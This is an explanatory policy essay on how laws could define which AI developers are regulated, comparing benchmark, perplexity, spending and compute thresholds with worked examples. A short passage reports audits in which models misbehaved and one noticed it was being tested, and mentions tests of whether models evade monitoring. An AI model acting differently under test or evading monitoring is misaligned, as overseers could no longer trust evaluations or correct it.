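A test that covers only "the most advanced" models works well if the aim is to follow the leaders, but less well if the aim is to prevent a particular harm. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, puts Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 169.9 and its successor, Fable 5.2, at 179.4. After Fable 5.2 came out, a rival that had matched Fable 5 in June could have argued that its own model was clearly inferior to the best. But if that model could help someone make a biological weapon in June, it could still do so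 afterwards. By November Anthropic also had an unreleased model that scored 186.3, so the law would need to specify whether models that outsiders have never seen count among "the most advanced".

A fixed standard avoids this problem, but benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. According to Understanding AI, scores above about 93% are nearly impossible without cheating, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 90% would soon have covered many unremarkable models. A regulator would have to keep replacing the tests and deciding which score on each new test matches the old standard.

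Legislators can also list worrying abilities instead of setting a score. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A list is most likely to cover ordinary products when it names an ability without saying how much of it is too much. Many such products can write software or act without supervision to some extent, so a list that named those abilities without setting a level would cover the coding agents that retailers and insurers use.

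The main drawback of testing is still that results come late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). A regulator could use the results for a developer's current model to set the precautions required for its next one. This would not work for a new developer, which has no earlier model to test.

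### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that comes earlier than most capability tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log *p* over all N tokens

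where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better.

OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). On some of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at around 0.76, and the company expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. If these scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 and 0.76 to about 2.1.

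This would limit how far known developers can go, whereas a spending threshold determines which developers have duties at all. Perplexity could also be used to determine this. Developers can measure it after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, while there is still time to take some precautions. However, they use different texts and divide text into tokens differently, so their results can't be compared directly. Measuring the error per character would correct for the different tokens. A regulator would also need its own secret collection of texts that no developer had trained on.

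*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and the paper lists their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
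|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss can show the least a model is likely to do, but not the most. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, makes a similar point about OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together though they are almost three years apart.

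Loss is also easy to manipulate. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. A developer that changed this schedule could report a higher loss without weakening the model it eventually sells. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so this would do almost no harm to its business. To look weak on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

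Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models with the same post-training, the larger ones misbehaved less, and scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing it was being tested.

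Kaplan would combine loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working at the companies would check the results. This is a sensible way to supervise five companies, but it is far too elaborate to use for identifying which ones need supervision.

### Three cases and three combinations

Three invented companies show how the tests differ. A laboratory with no revenue spends £400 million a year on research and used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train its best model. A bank with billions of pounds of revenue spends £150 million a year on AI, with £10 million going on fine-tuning an open model and the rest on subscriptions. A small company spends £19 million on answers from a strong model and £2 million on using those answers to train a near-frontier student model, which takes about 10^24 FLOP.

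| Does the test cover it? | Laboratory | Bank | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending over £100 million a year | Yes | Only if all AI spending counts | No |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Only if the teacher's compute counts |
| Revenue over $500 million | No | Yes | No |
| Capability close to the best models | Yes | Possibly, through its open model | Yes, once someone tests it |
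| Spending or 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Only if all AI spending counts | No |
| Spending and 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Spending and 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Only if the teacher's compute and cost count |
| Spending report, then a decision | Yes, after review | At most a report | Only if the regulator can call it in |

If a rule covers any developer that exceeds either a spending or a compute threshold, a developer has to stay below both to avoid it. The laboratory is covered because of its budget, even though its model is too small for California's test. But a mistake in either definition brings in the wrong companies. For example, the bank is covered if the drafter counts all AI spending.

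Requiring developers to meet both a spending and a compute threshold exempts the bank even if the spending definition is badly written, because the bank never trains a large model. But a developer can then escape by staying below either threshold. The laboratory spends four times the spending threshold, yet it is exempt if the compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP covers the laboratory and still exempts the bank. Of the purely numerical tests, this combination probably best separates frontier developers from ordinary users of AI.

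None of the numerical tests reliably covers the distilled model. The EU's approach of counting the teacher model's compute could cover it, but the small company may not know how much compute its supplier used, so the supplier would have to tell the regulator.

#### A threshold that only triggers a report

Under the last combination in the table, a developer that crossed the £100 million threshold would only have to report its spending, its largest training runs and its test results. A regulator would then use criteria in the Act to decide whether the full duties apply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute similarly, as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny.

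Mistakes near the line are cheap if companies above the threshold only have to file a report, and the regulator then picks which of them take on the full duties. Suppose a report costs a company £100,000 and the full duties cost £3 million a year. If the threshold wrongly catches 20 ordinary businesses, they spend a total of £2 million on reports instead of £60 million a year on duties that were never meant for them. Developers also gain less by hiding their spending, though one that expects to be picked would still be tempted.

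The disadvantage is that the regulator would have discretion, so companies would not know in advance whether they had to comply, and a minister could press the regulator to spare a national champion or pursue an unpopular company. Published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal would help. The regulator would also need staff who can assess a frontier model, which a numerical test does not require.

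A small developer that only distills models would never have to file a report. The regulator would therefore also need the power to call in any model, whatever it cost, if it had good evidence of a dangerous ability. That evidence might come from public test results, or from a frontier developer that notices a customer buying a trillion tokens. Without some limit, this power could worry every startup in the country, so the Act should restrict it to serious harms. For example, a draft bill from Anthropic would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

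### Changing the line as costs change

Any fixed line goes out of date, but whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. As budgets grow, more developers cross the line, so a legislator who wants to regulate only a handful has to raise it. A legislator who wants to cover every model above a given level of danger has to lower it, because better methods let developers build such models with less computing. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about 10^25 FLOP partly because Sacks wants to confine the rules to true frontier companies, while Anthropic worries about strong models that use little compute.

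The second effect is large. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of the training budget about every nine months. Over three years that is four doublings, so a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24. If the price of computing also fell by 30% a year, the cost of training a model that once took £100 million would be

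£100 million × (1/2)^4 × 0.7^3 ≈ £2.1 million

Lowering a spending threshold to £2.1 million to keep covering the same level of danger would also bring in thousands of ordinary businesses. A spending threshold can only track the biggest spenders, so a law meant to cover older dangerous abilities needs a capability test.

A law could keep track of the biggest spenders by setting the threshold as a share of the largest known research budget. At 5% of Anthropic's estimated $4.1 billion of research computing in 2025, the threshold would have been about £158 million. At 5% of its yearly rate in the first half of 2026, which includes some internal use, it would have been about £456 million. If Z.ai's spending had stayed at its 2025 rate of £282 million, it would have fallen below the threshold only because Anthropic was spending more. A minister could avoid such jumps by reviewing the whole field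 each year and adjusting the figure.

Legislators have been reluctant to let anyone else change which developers a law covers. SB 53 originally let California's Attorney General adjust this, but late amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can act on its advice. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's compute threshold itself when algorithms or hardware become more efficient.

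Revenue thresholds need less attention, because ordinary inflation is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford. A British minister with powers like the Commission's could review the spending and compute thresholds together each year and raise or lower them. Developers would need some protection from sudden changes, such as a rule that a lowered threshold does not apply to training runs already under way.
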